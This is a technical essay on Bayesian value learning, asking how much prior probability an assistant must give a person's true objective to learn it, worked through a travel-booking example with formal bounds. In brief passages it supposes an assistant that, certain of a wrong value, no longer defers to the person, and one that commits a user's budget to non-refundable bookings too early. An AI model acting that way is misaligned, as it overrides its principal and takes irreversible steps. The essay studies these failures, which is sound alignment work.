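# How much prior mass the true objective needs for value learning to work

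## The true objective as one hypothesis among many

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from what they do and say, and pursue that instead of a goal its designers wrote in advance. The case for it is that it is hard to write down a goal without leaving something out. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed machines that begin uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as evidence of them.

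The usual way to represent that uncertainty is Bayesian. Designers choose a set of objectives the person might have and spread probability over them, and the machine updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. A larger set is more likely to include the person's real objective but leaves it with less probability at the start, perhaps so little that the machine behaves for years as if the real objective were missing. The question is therefore how much starting probability the real objective needs, and when a small amount is no better than none.

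### A travel assistant

Suppose a software assistant books trips for a user, Nora. Its designers can think of three things she might care about: low cost, short travel time or low carbon emissions. Each is an objective, meaning a reward function that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes she wants more. Real travellers care about mixtures, but assume Nora cares only about low emissions. Low emissions is then the true objective, and the three candidates make up the hypothesis space.

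The assistant starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate before any evidence. Based on past customers, this might be 60% for cost, 30% for time and 10% for emissions. The prior probability of the true objective is called its prior mass, written w. Here the true objective is emissions, so w = 0.1.

To learn from choices, the assistant needs both a prior over objectives and a human model, which is an assumption about how an objective produces behaviour. Suppose the model is that Nora, choosing between two trips, picks the one her objective ranks higher 80% of the time and mistakenly picks the other 20% of the time. The model then gives the likelihood for each candidate objective, which is the probability that Nora would make the choice she did if that objective were hers.

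Nora now has to choose between a flight and a train. The flight is cheaper and faster, and the train emits less. She takes the train. If she cared about cost or time, this would be a slip, with probability 0.2. If she cared about emissions, it would have probability 0.8. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior:

P(objective | choice) = P(choice | objective) × P(objective) / P(choice)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the candidates, 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.26. Dividing each numerator by it gives the posterior, the assistant's revised belief. A week later Nora faces the same choice and takes the train again.

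| Objective | Prior | Likelihood of "train" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after one choice | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 46% | 24% |
| Time | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 23% | 12% |
| Emissions | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 31% | 64% |

Two choices move the emissions hypothesis from last place to first. Cost remains exactly twice as probable as time, because both hypotheses gave the same low probability to choosing the train. Only a different question, such as a choice between a slow, cheap coach and a fast, expensive train, would change that ratio.

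Odds make the arithmetic easier to follow. The odds of emissions against cost began at 1 to 6, and each train journey multiplied them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, and natural logarithms measure evidence in nats. One nat (about 1.44 bits) multiplies the odds by roughly 2.72, so a factor of four is 1.39 nats. But one time in five Nora slips and takes the flight, which counts 1.39 nats the other way. On average, each choice therefore provides 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats of evidence for emissions over cost.

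That average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true hypothesis and its rival. If p(x) is the true probability of observation x and q(x) is the rival's, it equals the sum over all x of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and the larger it is, the faster evidence builds up against the rival. It is zero only when the two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the learner could observe, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them.

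### The assistance game

So far the assistant has only watched. In practice it also acts, and Nora may change her behaviour because of it. The standard model of this situation is the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues, who studied it as the "hidden-goal MDP", and to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) lists the game's parts as follows, and the right-hand column applies them to the travel example.

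| Part of the game | In the travel example |
|---|---|
| States of the world | Trips on offer, dates, bookings so far |
| Actions of the human | Picking a trip, turning one down, giving an instruction |
| Actions of the robot | Suggesting, booking, asking |
| Goal parameter, which only the human observes | Cost, time or emissions |
| Shared reward, which depends on that parameter | How good the booked trip is by Nora's real objective |
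| Transition probabilities | How bookings and delays change what is on offer |
| Initial distribution over states and goals | The 60/30/10 prior, with the opening situation |
| Discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much later trips count against earlier ones |

Both players want the same thing, but only one knows what it is. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell contrasted this with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming the person does not know the machine is watching. People who know a machine is learning from them act differently. Nora, for example, might turn down a flight she would otherwise have tolerated, to make her priorities clear.

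This complicates the likelihood, because how strongly one refusal counts as evidence depends on Nora's whole strategy, including what she would have done under each of the other objectives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* singles out this dependence as a distinctive feature of these games. The guarantees also depend on the prior. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) reports that a robot solving such a game has non-negative value to the human, but only under assumptions about the prior's bias and its support (the set of candidates with positive mass).

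### Why zero is permanent

Suppose instead that Nora dislikes flying and doesn't care about emissions. The designers never thought of that, so "avoid flying" has a prior mass of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior stays at zero however many trips the assistant observes, while the assistant grows steadily more confident that Nora cares about emissions. Excluding the true objective this way differs from giving it a prior mass of one in a trillion, which repeated multiplication by four can make large. The designers could add the missing candidate later, but they would then be writing a new prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify when to do that.

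Cromwell's rule is to assign probabilities of exactly zero or one only to statements that logic alone settles. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

Russell gives the same advice for machines: "Always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible." In his example, a robot is certain that a woman named Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she values it at 12. The robot becomes certain of 25 cents, the nearest value it allows, and from then on has no reason to defer to her. Letting the value be any number, including negative ones, fixes this case. It doesn't help if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, because no single number describes that preference. It also doesn't help if she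 cares about something the designers left off the list of attributes. A robot whose list covers sea level, rainfall and ozone, but not the colour of the sky, will turn the sky orange for a slight gain on the listed attributes. The advice is therefore easy to follow only for objectives the designers can already describe. Russell's answer is a prior that allows for an unbounded number of unknown attributes, but in 2019 he knew of no working system that had one.

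### Realisability and the grain of truth

What Russell asks for is known more generally as realisability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as the assumption that the prior gives nonzero probability to the process generating the observations. In value learning, that process includes both Nora's objective and everything that turns it into clicks on a booking page. An assistant whose prior includes emissions but whose model of humans is wrong therefore doesn't meet the assumption, and misspecification covers that failure as well as a missing objective.

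Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realisability, a Bayesian learner still predicts as well as the best hypothesis in its set, up to a limited loss that depends on that hypothesis's prior. But it can lose nearly all its other guarantees. Its beliefs may oscillate forever, its stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and its estimates of latent variables, the unobserved quantities behind the data, may be bad. This is a problem for value learning because a person's objective is a latent variable. An assistant could predict Nora's bookings very well and still be wrong about what she wants, and the error would show up only when it started booking kinds of trips she had never had the chance to choose.

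They also doubt that a realistic agent could fully meet the condition. An agent smaller than its world cannot store even one exact model of it, and people are among the more complicated things in that world. Realisability in value learning is probably best read as an idealisation, and the practical question is how close the nearest hypothesis must be to the truth.

Game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth", a phrase associated with Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 work on repeated games. As *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) summarises the result, play converges on an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use and plays the best reply to its own beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

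The condition is harder to satisfy than it looks when players model each other. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They consider the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who holds any prior over this set and replies optimally ends up playing a strategy in the set, so two such players each have a grain of truth about the other. If the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the optimal reply to beliefs over the larger set is no longer in the set, and the players lose their grain of truth. Adding a hypothesis has removed the truth from the hypothesis space, which could not happen with an opponent whose behaviour was fixed in advance. Leike and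 colleagues did construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal replies to it, so the problem can be overcome in theory. But it can still arise when a user and an assistant each form beliefs about the other's strategy, and adding more candidate strategies does not guarantee that they avoid it.

### What breadth costs

Cromwell's rule sets no lower limit on how small a positive probability may be, so it is easy to overlook that including more objectives spreads the prior more thinly. Because probabilities sum to one, at most a hundred objectives can have a prior mass of 1% or more, and at most a million can have one in a million or more, however large the hypothesis space is. If the travel designers move from three equally weighted objectives to a thousand, w falls from a third to a thousandth. They could instead keep 90% for the original three and split 10% among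 the new ones, but then a true objective that wasn't among the original three would get almost no prior mass.

According to *AssistanceZero*, the few earlier studies of small assistance games used around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A uniform prior over that space would obey Cromwell's rule but give the true objective a mass of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Broader priors also require more computation. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that the inference methods of the time could not track the uncertainty that truly advanced systems would require.

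### Whether the prior is the right thing to worry about

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is of little use, and that almost the whole problem is how to update it. A machine can't observe preferences, so its designers have to choose an assumption that links behaviour to preference, which Armstrong calls a bridging law. The machine's conclusions depend on which one they choose.

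The travel example supports Armstrong's point. Suppose the 60/30/10 prior and Nora's two train journeys stay the same, and only the human model changes. If the assistant assumes that she books whatever appears first on the page nine times in ten, and the train appeared first both times, every objective gets the same likelihood and the posterior is still 60/30/10. If it assumes that she picks the trip she likes less 80% of the time, the probability of the emissions objective drops to 0.7%. Armstrong's own example uses the bridging law that people know their true reward and act on it with some noise. Under that law, a machine that gives someone heroin and then sees them ask for more has found evidence that they wanted heroin. He thinks the weaker law, that people have a noisy impression of their reward, is also false, and expects learning under it to end badly for almost any prior. The accurate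 statement, that people have an imperfect impression of what they want and are biased in pursuing it, is too vague to compute with.

"Almost any prior" seems too strong a claim to apply to every error in a human model. An assistant that assumed Nora followed her objective 70% of the time, when the real figure was 80%, would still settle on emissions, but more slowly. The harmful errors are those that change which objective best explains her behaviour, as in the heroin case.

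Armstrong's proposed repair is a joint prior over reward functions and human policies. Each hypothesis pairs an objective with a human model, so the bridging assumptions are part of the prior and the update is plain Bayes' rule. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes its users similarly, giving each possible type a "taste" and a degree of bounded rationality. Learning then depends on the prior mass of the correct pair, which can be much smaller than the mass of the objective alone. If the emissions objective has 10%, and the correct human model has 5% given that objective, the correct pair starts at 0.5%.

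### Any mass, how much, and against which rivals

Three questions about whether a prior is good enough are easy to confuse. The first is whether the true objective has any mass, because if it has none, no evidence will help. The second is how much mass it has, which determines how far behind it starts and so how much evidence it needs to catch up. The third is how much mass its closest rivals have, meaning the hypotheses whose predictions are nearly the same as its own.

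Knowing w is not enough to answer that last question. Suppose Nora cares about emissions, as before, but the designers add "avoid flying" with a prior of 50%, taken entirely from cost. The prior is now 10% cost, 30% time, 50% avoid flying and 10% emissions, so w is still 0.1. After the same two train journeys, emissions has a posterior of 16%, compared with 64% without the added hypothesis, and avoid flying has 80%. The two objectives agree about every choice between a plane and a train, so their ratio stays at five to one no matter how many of these choices she makes. A choice between a diesel train and an electric one would start to separate them.

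## How evidence makes up for a low prior

A true objective with a low prior starts out less probable than its rivals, but each informative choice multiplies its odds, so it can catch up sooner than the size of the gap suggests. How long this takes is easiest to calculate when the assistant only watches and its set of candidate objectives is finite or countable. Continuous spaces need separate treatment because each individual objective may have zero prior mass.

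### The waiting time against one rival

Suppose there is only one rival, which has all the prior mass that the true objective lacks, and let p(x) and q(x) again be the probabilities of choice x under the true objective and the rival. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other cancels the denominator they share, which in logarithms leaves:

ln(posterior odds) = ln[w/(1 − w)] + ln[p(x₁)/q(x₁)] + … + ln[p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

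When w is small, the first term is about −ln(1/w). Every later term is the evidence from one choice. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe this sum as a random process that starts at the log prior odds and rises on average by the KL divergence with each observation. The odds are even when the sum reaches zero, which takes about

n ≈ ln(1/w) / KL

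observations. The prior enters this formula only through its logarithm, while the KL divergence divides the whole thing. Making w a million times smaller adds 13.8 nats to the deficit. Making the rival ten times harder to distinguish makes the wait ten times longer.

A common human model gives Nora a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of picking the better of two options, where d is the difference in reward between them. If d is 1, she picks the better option with probability 0.731. A rival objective that ranks the options the other way round gives that choice a probability of 0.269. Each choice moves the log odds by one nat, toward the true objective if she picks the better option and toward the rival if she picks the worse one, so the true objective gains an average of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.46 nats per choice. With a prior of 10⁻⁶, the true objective starts 13.8 nats behind, so Nora must pick the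 better option 14 more times than the worse one for it to overtake the rival. Thirty choices are typically enough, since she will pick the better option in about 22 of them and the worse one in about 8.

Another rival might rank the options correctly but imply a slightly weaker preference, predicting that Nora picks the better one with probability 0.70. The KL divergence then drops to 0.0023 nats.

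| Prior of the true objective | Choices to reach even odds, rival gives 0.269 | Choices to reach even odds, rival gives 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 940 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 5,900 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 2,000 | 390,000 |

A true objective with a 10% prior and a close rival takes about thirty times as many choices to reach even odds as one with a prior of one in a million and a distant rival. These waits are averages, and the wait of 30 choices has a standard deviation of about 10, while the wait of 5,900 has one of about 2,200. Going from even odds to 99% takes another 4.6 nats of evidence, which is 10 more choices against the distant rival and about 2,000 more against the close one.

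Bengio and colleagues show that even when the true hypothesis has many rivals, its posterior still goes to 1 with probability one if it has positive prior mass, no two hypotheses make identical predictions, and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This result holds for any countable list of hypotheses, but it doesn't give a general rate of convergence.

### A limit on total prediction error

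The waiting time depends on the rival, but the assistant's prediction accuracy has a guarantee that depends only on w. Ray Solomonoff proved this guarantee in 1978 for sequences of zeros and ones, and Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives it for any finite set of symbols.

A Bayesian learner predicts the next choice by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Call this averaged prediction m(x). When choice x occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the true hypothesis by p(x)/m(x). After n choices, its posterior is therefore

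w × [p(x₁)/m(x₁)] × … × [p(xₙ)/m(xₙ)]

where each p and m takes the earlier choices into account. A posterior can't be more than 1, so the product of the ratios can't be more than 1/w. Taking logarithms gives

ln[p(x₁)/m(x₁)] + … + ln[p(xₙ)/m(xₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w)

The expected value of each term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's prediction at that step. The total expected KL error is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the learner predicts. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* has an equally short proof, which starts from the fact that the averaged probability of any whole sequence is at least w times its true probability.

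For a prior of 10⁻⁶, the limit is 13.8 nats over the assistant's whole lifetime, and for 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ it is 921. The limit doesn't depend on how many rivals there are or whether the choices are independent. Hutter also shows how such a limit restricts the number of bad predictions. If Nora always has two options and w is 10⁻⁶, the assistant's probabilities will be wrong by more than ten percentage points at most about 690 times on average.

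Fewer of these errors lead to a wrong guess about what she will do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that if the true probabilities always differ from one half by at least some margin, the expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most the total KL error divided by that margin. The margin in Nora's case is 0.231, so an assistant with a prior of 10⁻⁶ would make, on average, at most about 60 more wrong guesses than one that knew her objective from the start. With a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, it would make at most about 4,000 more.

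The limit also explains why the true objective takes so long to overtake a close rival. Thirty choices at 0.46 nats each and 5,900 choices at 0.0023 nats each both total about 13.8 nats. The close rival can lead for so long only because believing in it makes the assistant's predictions so little worse.

The results above concern averages, and an unlucky start can do as much damage as a low prior. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, consider a fair coin and a rival hypothesis under which every toss comes up heads. A run of ten heads has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and it multiplies the odds of the rival by 1,024, as if the prior of the truth had been about a thousand times smaller. The first tail refutes the rival, but until then the learner's predictions keep getting worse. Their theorem limits how much error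 such runs are likely to cause. When the truth has prior w = 10⁻⁶, the total KL error exceeds about 510 nats with probability at most 1 in 1,000. Markov's inequality, the simplest argument, gives a much weaker bound of 13,800 nats at the same probability.

### Predicting well without knowing the objective

In the proof above, the true hypothesis gains probability only when the learner's prediction differs from the true one. A learner that already predicts correctly therefore stops learning, even if its beliefs about the objective are wrong, so the limit on prediction error doesn't guarantee that it will identify the objective. If two objectives give every observation the same likelihood, no amount of evidence will show the learner which one is true.

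Counting correct guesses is an even weaker test. Leike gives the example of a learner that always assigns probability 1/4 to an event whose true probability is 1/3. Both probabilities lead to the same guess every time, that the event won't happen. The learner therefore makes no more mistakes than someone who knows the true probability, even though its own estimate stays wrong.

The limit on total error also doesn't determine when the errors happen. Suppose the rival agrees with Nora's true objective except on trips for family emergencies, which it gets backwards and which make up one booking in a thousand. The evidence per booking then averages 0.46/1,000 nats, so a true objective with a prior of 10⁻⁶ takes about 30,000 bookings to reach even odds. Until then, the assistant predicts nearly every booking correctly, but its errors are on the trips that probably matter most to her.

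The number of rivals matters for identification too. The figure of 2,000 choices for a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ assumed a single rival that got every choice backwards. Under a uniform prior over 10⁴⁰⁰ objectives, as in the environment of *AssistanceZero*, the rivals also disagree with each other. If they split evenly on a choice, the averaged prediction is 50%, and the KL divergence between 0.731 and 0.5 is only 0.11 nats. With this much noise, no choice between two options can provide more information than that on average across the objectives. Singling out one objective therefore takes at least about 8,300 choices, even if the assistant sees only the most informative ones. This is about four times the single-rival figure but tiny compared with 10⁴⁰⁰.

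### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about beliefs over the whole future, not just the next choice. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that any event the learner gives zero probability must have a true probability of zero. Under this condition, the distance between the learner's forecast and the true distribution shrinks to zero with probability one.

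Positive prior mass on the truth is enough to meet this requirement. The learner's probability for an event is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so it can be zero only if the true hypothesis also gives the event zero probability. The convergence also covers statements that no finite record could settle, such as "Nora will never take another short flight". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that the theorem doesn't need a stationary environment. Nora's habits can change over the years as long as the true hypothesis describes how they change.

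*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient for merging. The condition applies to predictions rather than objectives, so if an assistant has left out Nora's true objective, its predictions can still merge with the truth if another hypothesis on its list predicts the same behaviour.

The theorem doesn't specify how fast learning happens, and the prior w doesn't appear in it. Priors of 10% and 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ both meet its condition, so it is a poor guide to whether a prior is large enough in practice. The ln(1/w) limit is more useful here because it is 2.3 nats for the first prior and 921 nats for the second.

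### Acting well after a logarithmic number of examples

A system that predicts Nora's choices well may not book trips well. Recent work on learning from demonstrations studies the second skill directly, and the amount of data needed there also grows only with the logarithm of the size of the hypothesis space.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li et al., 2025) considers a learner with a finite class of possible reward functions, each of which determines which answers to a question are correct. A question may have many correct answers. For each question, the learner answers and then sees a correct answer from a demonstrator, but it never finds out whether its own was right. In the travel example, the questions are Nora's requests and the demonstrations are trips she was happy with.

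The obvious method is to discard every reward function that a demonstration contradicts and let the rest vote. With a million candidates, this can make about half a million mistakes in the worst case. Joshi and colleagues get the number down to 19 with a small change. Every reward function starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it. After each demonstration, it does the following:

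- It sets the weight to zero if the reward function counts the demonstrated answer as wrong.
- It doubles the weight if the reward function counts the demonstrated answer as correct and the learner's own answer as wrong.
- It leaves the other weights alone.

The total weight never grows, because the learner chose the answer with the most support and so deletes at least as much weight as it adds by doubling. Each reward function starts with a weight of 1, so the starting total is the number of reward functions. The true reward function is never deleted, and its weight doubles at each mistake, reaching 2^M after M mistakes. Since 2^M can't exceed the starting total, M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of reward functions, which is 1,328 mistakes for 10⁴⁰⁰ reward functions. If the starting weights are instead unequal and sum to one, the same argument gives a limit of log₂(1/w), where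 w is the true reward function's starting weight.

The doubling step isn't part of Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian assistant would not automatically have this guarantee. But the logarithm is the same as before, since equal weights on N reward functions give each a prior of 1/N.

Joshi and colleagues then convert the mistake limit into a sample size. Suppose the learner should do almost as well as the demonstrator on new questions of the same kind, with a shortfall in average reward of at most ε and a probability of failure of at most δ. If the demonstrator always gives a best answer, the number of demonstrations needed is of the order of

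(log N + log(1/δ)) / ε

For an imperfect demonstrator, the ε in the denominator becomes ε². *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves matching lower bounds. For some reward classes, no method that gives a single answer can avoid the log N term or, when demonstrators are imperfect, the ε².

Chakraborty and Ma explain the ε² with a case where there are two answers and the demonstrator gives the right one only slightly more than half the time. If the split is 52 to 48, each demonstration provides on average only 0.0032 nats of evidence against a rival that swaps the answers, and halving the imbalance divides that by four. An assistant can avoid this problem by offering more than one answer. If it shows Nora both trips and she judges it by the better one, it doesn't need to work out which she prefers. Chakraborty and Ma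 show that offering two answers is enough to bring the requirement back to 1/ε for any demonstrator.

None of these results requires the learner to find the true reward function. Joshi and colleagues' method hedges across the whole class, and its statistical guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee is good evidence that a very large hypothesis space doesn't have to make an assistant bad at routine bookings, but it doesn't cover requests unlike any the assistant has seen.

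### When the evidence runs out

So far the learner has had as long as it needed. Now suppose the assistant has to commit to something after Nora makes n choices, each of which provides I nats of evidence on average. If w is small, the final odds of the true objective are typically about w × e^(nI). They reach one to one only if w is at least about e^(−nI).

If w is far below that threshold, the true objective is still almost as improbable at the end of the period as it was at the start. An assistant that acts on its most probable objective will then do exactly what it would have done with w = 0. So will an assistant that weighs objectives by their probability, unless vastly more is at stake under the true objective than under the others. This is effective exclusion. The table gives the priors at which it stops for the two rivals used earlier.

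| Choices available | Prior needed for even odds, rival gives 0.269 | Prior needed for even odds, rival gives 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 49% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰ | 44% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰¹ | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Against the distant rival, 100 choices raise the true objective's probability to near certainty from a prior of either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁵, though the smaller prior takes about 45 more choices to get there. A prior of 10⁻³⁰ rises only to about 10⁻¹⁰. Against the close rival, 100 choices barely change the probabilities, so whichever objective started ahead will probably finish ahead.

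The threshold is approximate because the strength of the evidence varies by chance. Over 100 choices, the evidence against the distant rival has a standard deviation of about 9 nats, which is a factor of several thousand in the odds. But no choice in this example can add more than one nat, so 100 choices can add at most 100 nats, too few to bring a prior below about 10⁻⁴⁴ to even odds.

A short horizon also helps because a nearly correct hypothesis can substitute for the true one. Hutter shows that if the true hypothesis is missing but another is within c nats of it over the whole period, the limit on prediction error still applies, with the substitute's prior multiplied by e^(−c). Suppose the assistant has the 0.70 hypothesis but not the true 0.731. Over 1,000 choices, c is 2.3 nats, so a 1% prior on the substitute gives the same guarantee as a 0.1% prior on the true hypothesis. Over 10,000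 choices, c is 23 nats, and the same 1% prior gives a guarantee no better than a prior below 10⁻¹² on the true hypothesis. An approximate objective may therefore be good enough for an assistant that will be retrained next month, but less so for one that will run for decades.

### What these figures assume

The calculations measure evidence in nats and assume that each observation provides some. Thirty train journeys on a subscription that renews automatically reflect one choice, and an assistant that counted them separately would become confident far too early. A thousand choices between a cheap flight and an expensive one provide very little evidence about how much the traveller cares about emissions if both flights emit the same amount.

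They also assume that the human model is right. The average evidence per choice is the average of ln[p(x)/q(x)] over Nora's actual choices, which equals the KL divergence only if p describes her behaviour correctly. Otherwise it can be smaller, or even negative, in which case more data count against the true objective.

For example, suppose Nora's true objective makes 11 trips acceptable and a rival makes 10 acceptable, with only one trip on both lists. Nora always books that one out of habit. The assistant assumes that she picks at random among acceptable trips, so each booking has a likelihood of 1/11 under the true objective and 1/10 under the rival. Every booking therefore favours the rival by a factor of 1.1, and after about 50 bookings the rival overtakes the true objective, even if the true objective started with a 99% prior. The assistant then books at random from the rival's list,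 and nine times out of ten Nora gets a trip she doesn't want. Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing whichever hypothesis best fits the data. It can fail almost every time, however many demonstrations it is given, even with just two reward functions and a demonstrator who is always correct.

Finally, the assistant must not do anything costly while it is still learning. With a prior of 10⁻⁶ and the distant rival, the true objective typically has a probability of only about 1% after 20 choices. If the assistant spends Nora's travel budget on non-refundable flights in that time, it will be very confident in the wrong objective when it does. The next ten choices would have changed its mind, but they will come too late. Once its bookings affect which choices Nora faces, it may never see those ten.

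## When no single objective has positive mass

Once objectives can vary continuously, no single objective has positive probability. Suppose the assistant describes Nora's usual choice between a train and a flight with a single number θ, the extra reward she gets from taking the train. Her true θ is 1, so under the earlier human model she takes the train with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) = 0.731. The designers don't know her θ, so they spread the prior evenly over all numbers from −5 to 5. The value 1 then has zero prior mass, as does every other value.

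The assistant still learns, even though this prior excludes every objective by the definition used so far, because ranges of values have positive mass. The range from 0.8 to 1.2 starts with 4% of the mass and has about 95% on average after 1,000 choices. That is good enough, since an assistant that believes θ is 0.99 will book almost the same trips as one that believes it is 1. In a continuous space, w therefore has to mean the prior mass of the objectives close to the true one, and its value depends on how close we require them to be.

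### Measuring closeness in nats

KL divergence measures how easily a learner can tell two hypotheses apart, and hypotheses that are hard to tell apart count as close. A KL neighbourhood of the truth is the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from it is below some limit. Statisticians usually write the limit as ε², because ε then behaves like an ordinary distance. In Nora's case, the divergence is about 0.1 × (θ − 1)² nats per choice when θ is near 1. A limit of 0.0023 nats, the divergence of the close rival in the earlier examples, includes every θ from about 0.85 to 1.15, a range that contains 3% of the prior mass.

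The useful limit on a hypothesis's distance from the truth shrinks as the amount of data grows. If a hypothesis is within 1/n nats per choice of the truth, its log-likelihood after n choices is only about one nat lower, so the data barely distinguish the two. Such hypotheses make up 6% of the prior when n is 100, 2% when n is 1,000 and 0.06% when n is a million.

The ln(1/w) limit on total prediction error has a continuous version that uses this idea. Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, show that for any KL neighbourhood, the total expected error over n independent observations is at most

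nε² + ln(1/prior mass of the neighbourhood)

The first term is the loss from predicting with an approximation of the true objective, and the second is the loss while learning which objectives are close enough. For 1,000 choices and a limit of 0.001 nats, the total is 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 nats. The bound includes only the prior mass near the true objective, so good average predictions don't depend on how the designers spread the rest.

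### Schwartz's theorem

Identifying the truth takes more than predicting well. In the 1940s, Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian learner's beliefs converge on the truth for almost every possible truth, under mild conditions. But "almost every" is relative to the prior, and Kleijn and Zhao (2017) point out in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* that the set of exceptions can be very large. Nora's exact objective has zero mass, so Doob's theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner's beliefs will converge on it.

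Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a particular true distribution, and that the prior gives positive mass to every KL neighbourhood of that distribution, however small the neighbourhood. The posterior is then weakly consistent, which means that for any smooth, bounded quantity, the posterior probability goes to zero for the set of hypotheses that get its average wrong by at least a fixed amount.

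A stricter standard is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities outcome by outcome. Kleijn and Zhao give a version of the theorem for this distance that also requires that, for any given radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the hypothesis space. If Nora always picks from the same short menu, the two standards are equivalent.

In the proof, the posterior probability of the distant hypotheses is a fraction. The numerator is the prior-weighted total of their likelihoods relative to the truth, and the denominator is the same total over all hypotheses. Distant hypotheses lose a roughly constant number of nats per observation, so the numerator shrinks exponentially, perhaps like e^(−0.01n). Hypotheses within 0.001 nats of the truth keep the denominator above roughly their prior mass times e^(−0.001n). Whatever the numerator's rate, Schwartz's condition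 guarantees a neighbourhood of the truth whose contribution shrinks more slowly, so the fraction goes to zero.

Some models cannot meet Schwartz's condition when no single objective has positive prior mass. Suppose that, in the human model, Nora accepts every trip within her budget and refuses every trip above it. A hypothesis that sets her budget one euro too low gives zero probability to an acceptance that will eventually happen, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Every KL neighbourhood then contains only the exact budget, which has no mass. Kleijn and Zhao discuss a similar model, a distribution on an interval of known width but unknown position, and prove consistency in another way. The assistant would still learn the budget quickly, because each answer narrows the range. Schwartz's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Hard cut-offs are still a bad choice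 in a human model, because a single mistaken booking would permanently rule out Nora's true budget.

### How much mass a given accuracy needs

Like the merging theorem, Schwartz's theorem accepts any positive mass and gives no idea of how long learning takes. Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart addressed this in 2000. They looked for conditions under which the posterior contracts at rate ε_n, meaning that after n observations nearly all of it lies within a fixed multiple of ε_n of the truth. Their main condition is

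prior mass of {hypotheses with KL ≤ ε_n² and V ≤ ε_n²} ≥ e^(−Cnε_n²)

- ε_n is the radius of the neighbourhood. It shrinks as n grows, but slowly enough that nε_n² still goes to infinity.
- nε_n² is the most that a hypothesis in the neighbourhood can be expected to lose to the truth over all n observations, in nats.
- V is the average squared log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the hypothesis. It keeps out hypotheses that usually lose little but occasionally lose a huge amount.
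- C is a positive constant that doesn't change with n.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into ln(1/mass) ≤ Cnε_n². The left side measures how hard the neighbourhood is to find, and it can be at most a fixed multiple of nε_n², which measures the total error from accepting an objective in the neighbourhood instead of the true one. A smaller radius makes the condition harder to satisfy because the neighbourhood has less mass, which raises the left side, and the right side shrinks. The best rate is the smallest radius that satisfies the condition.

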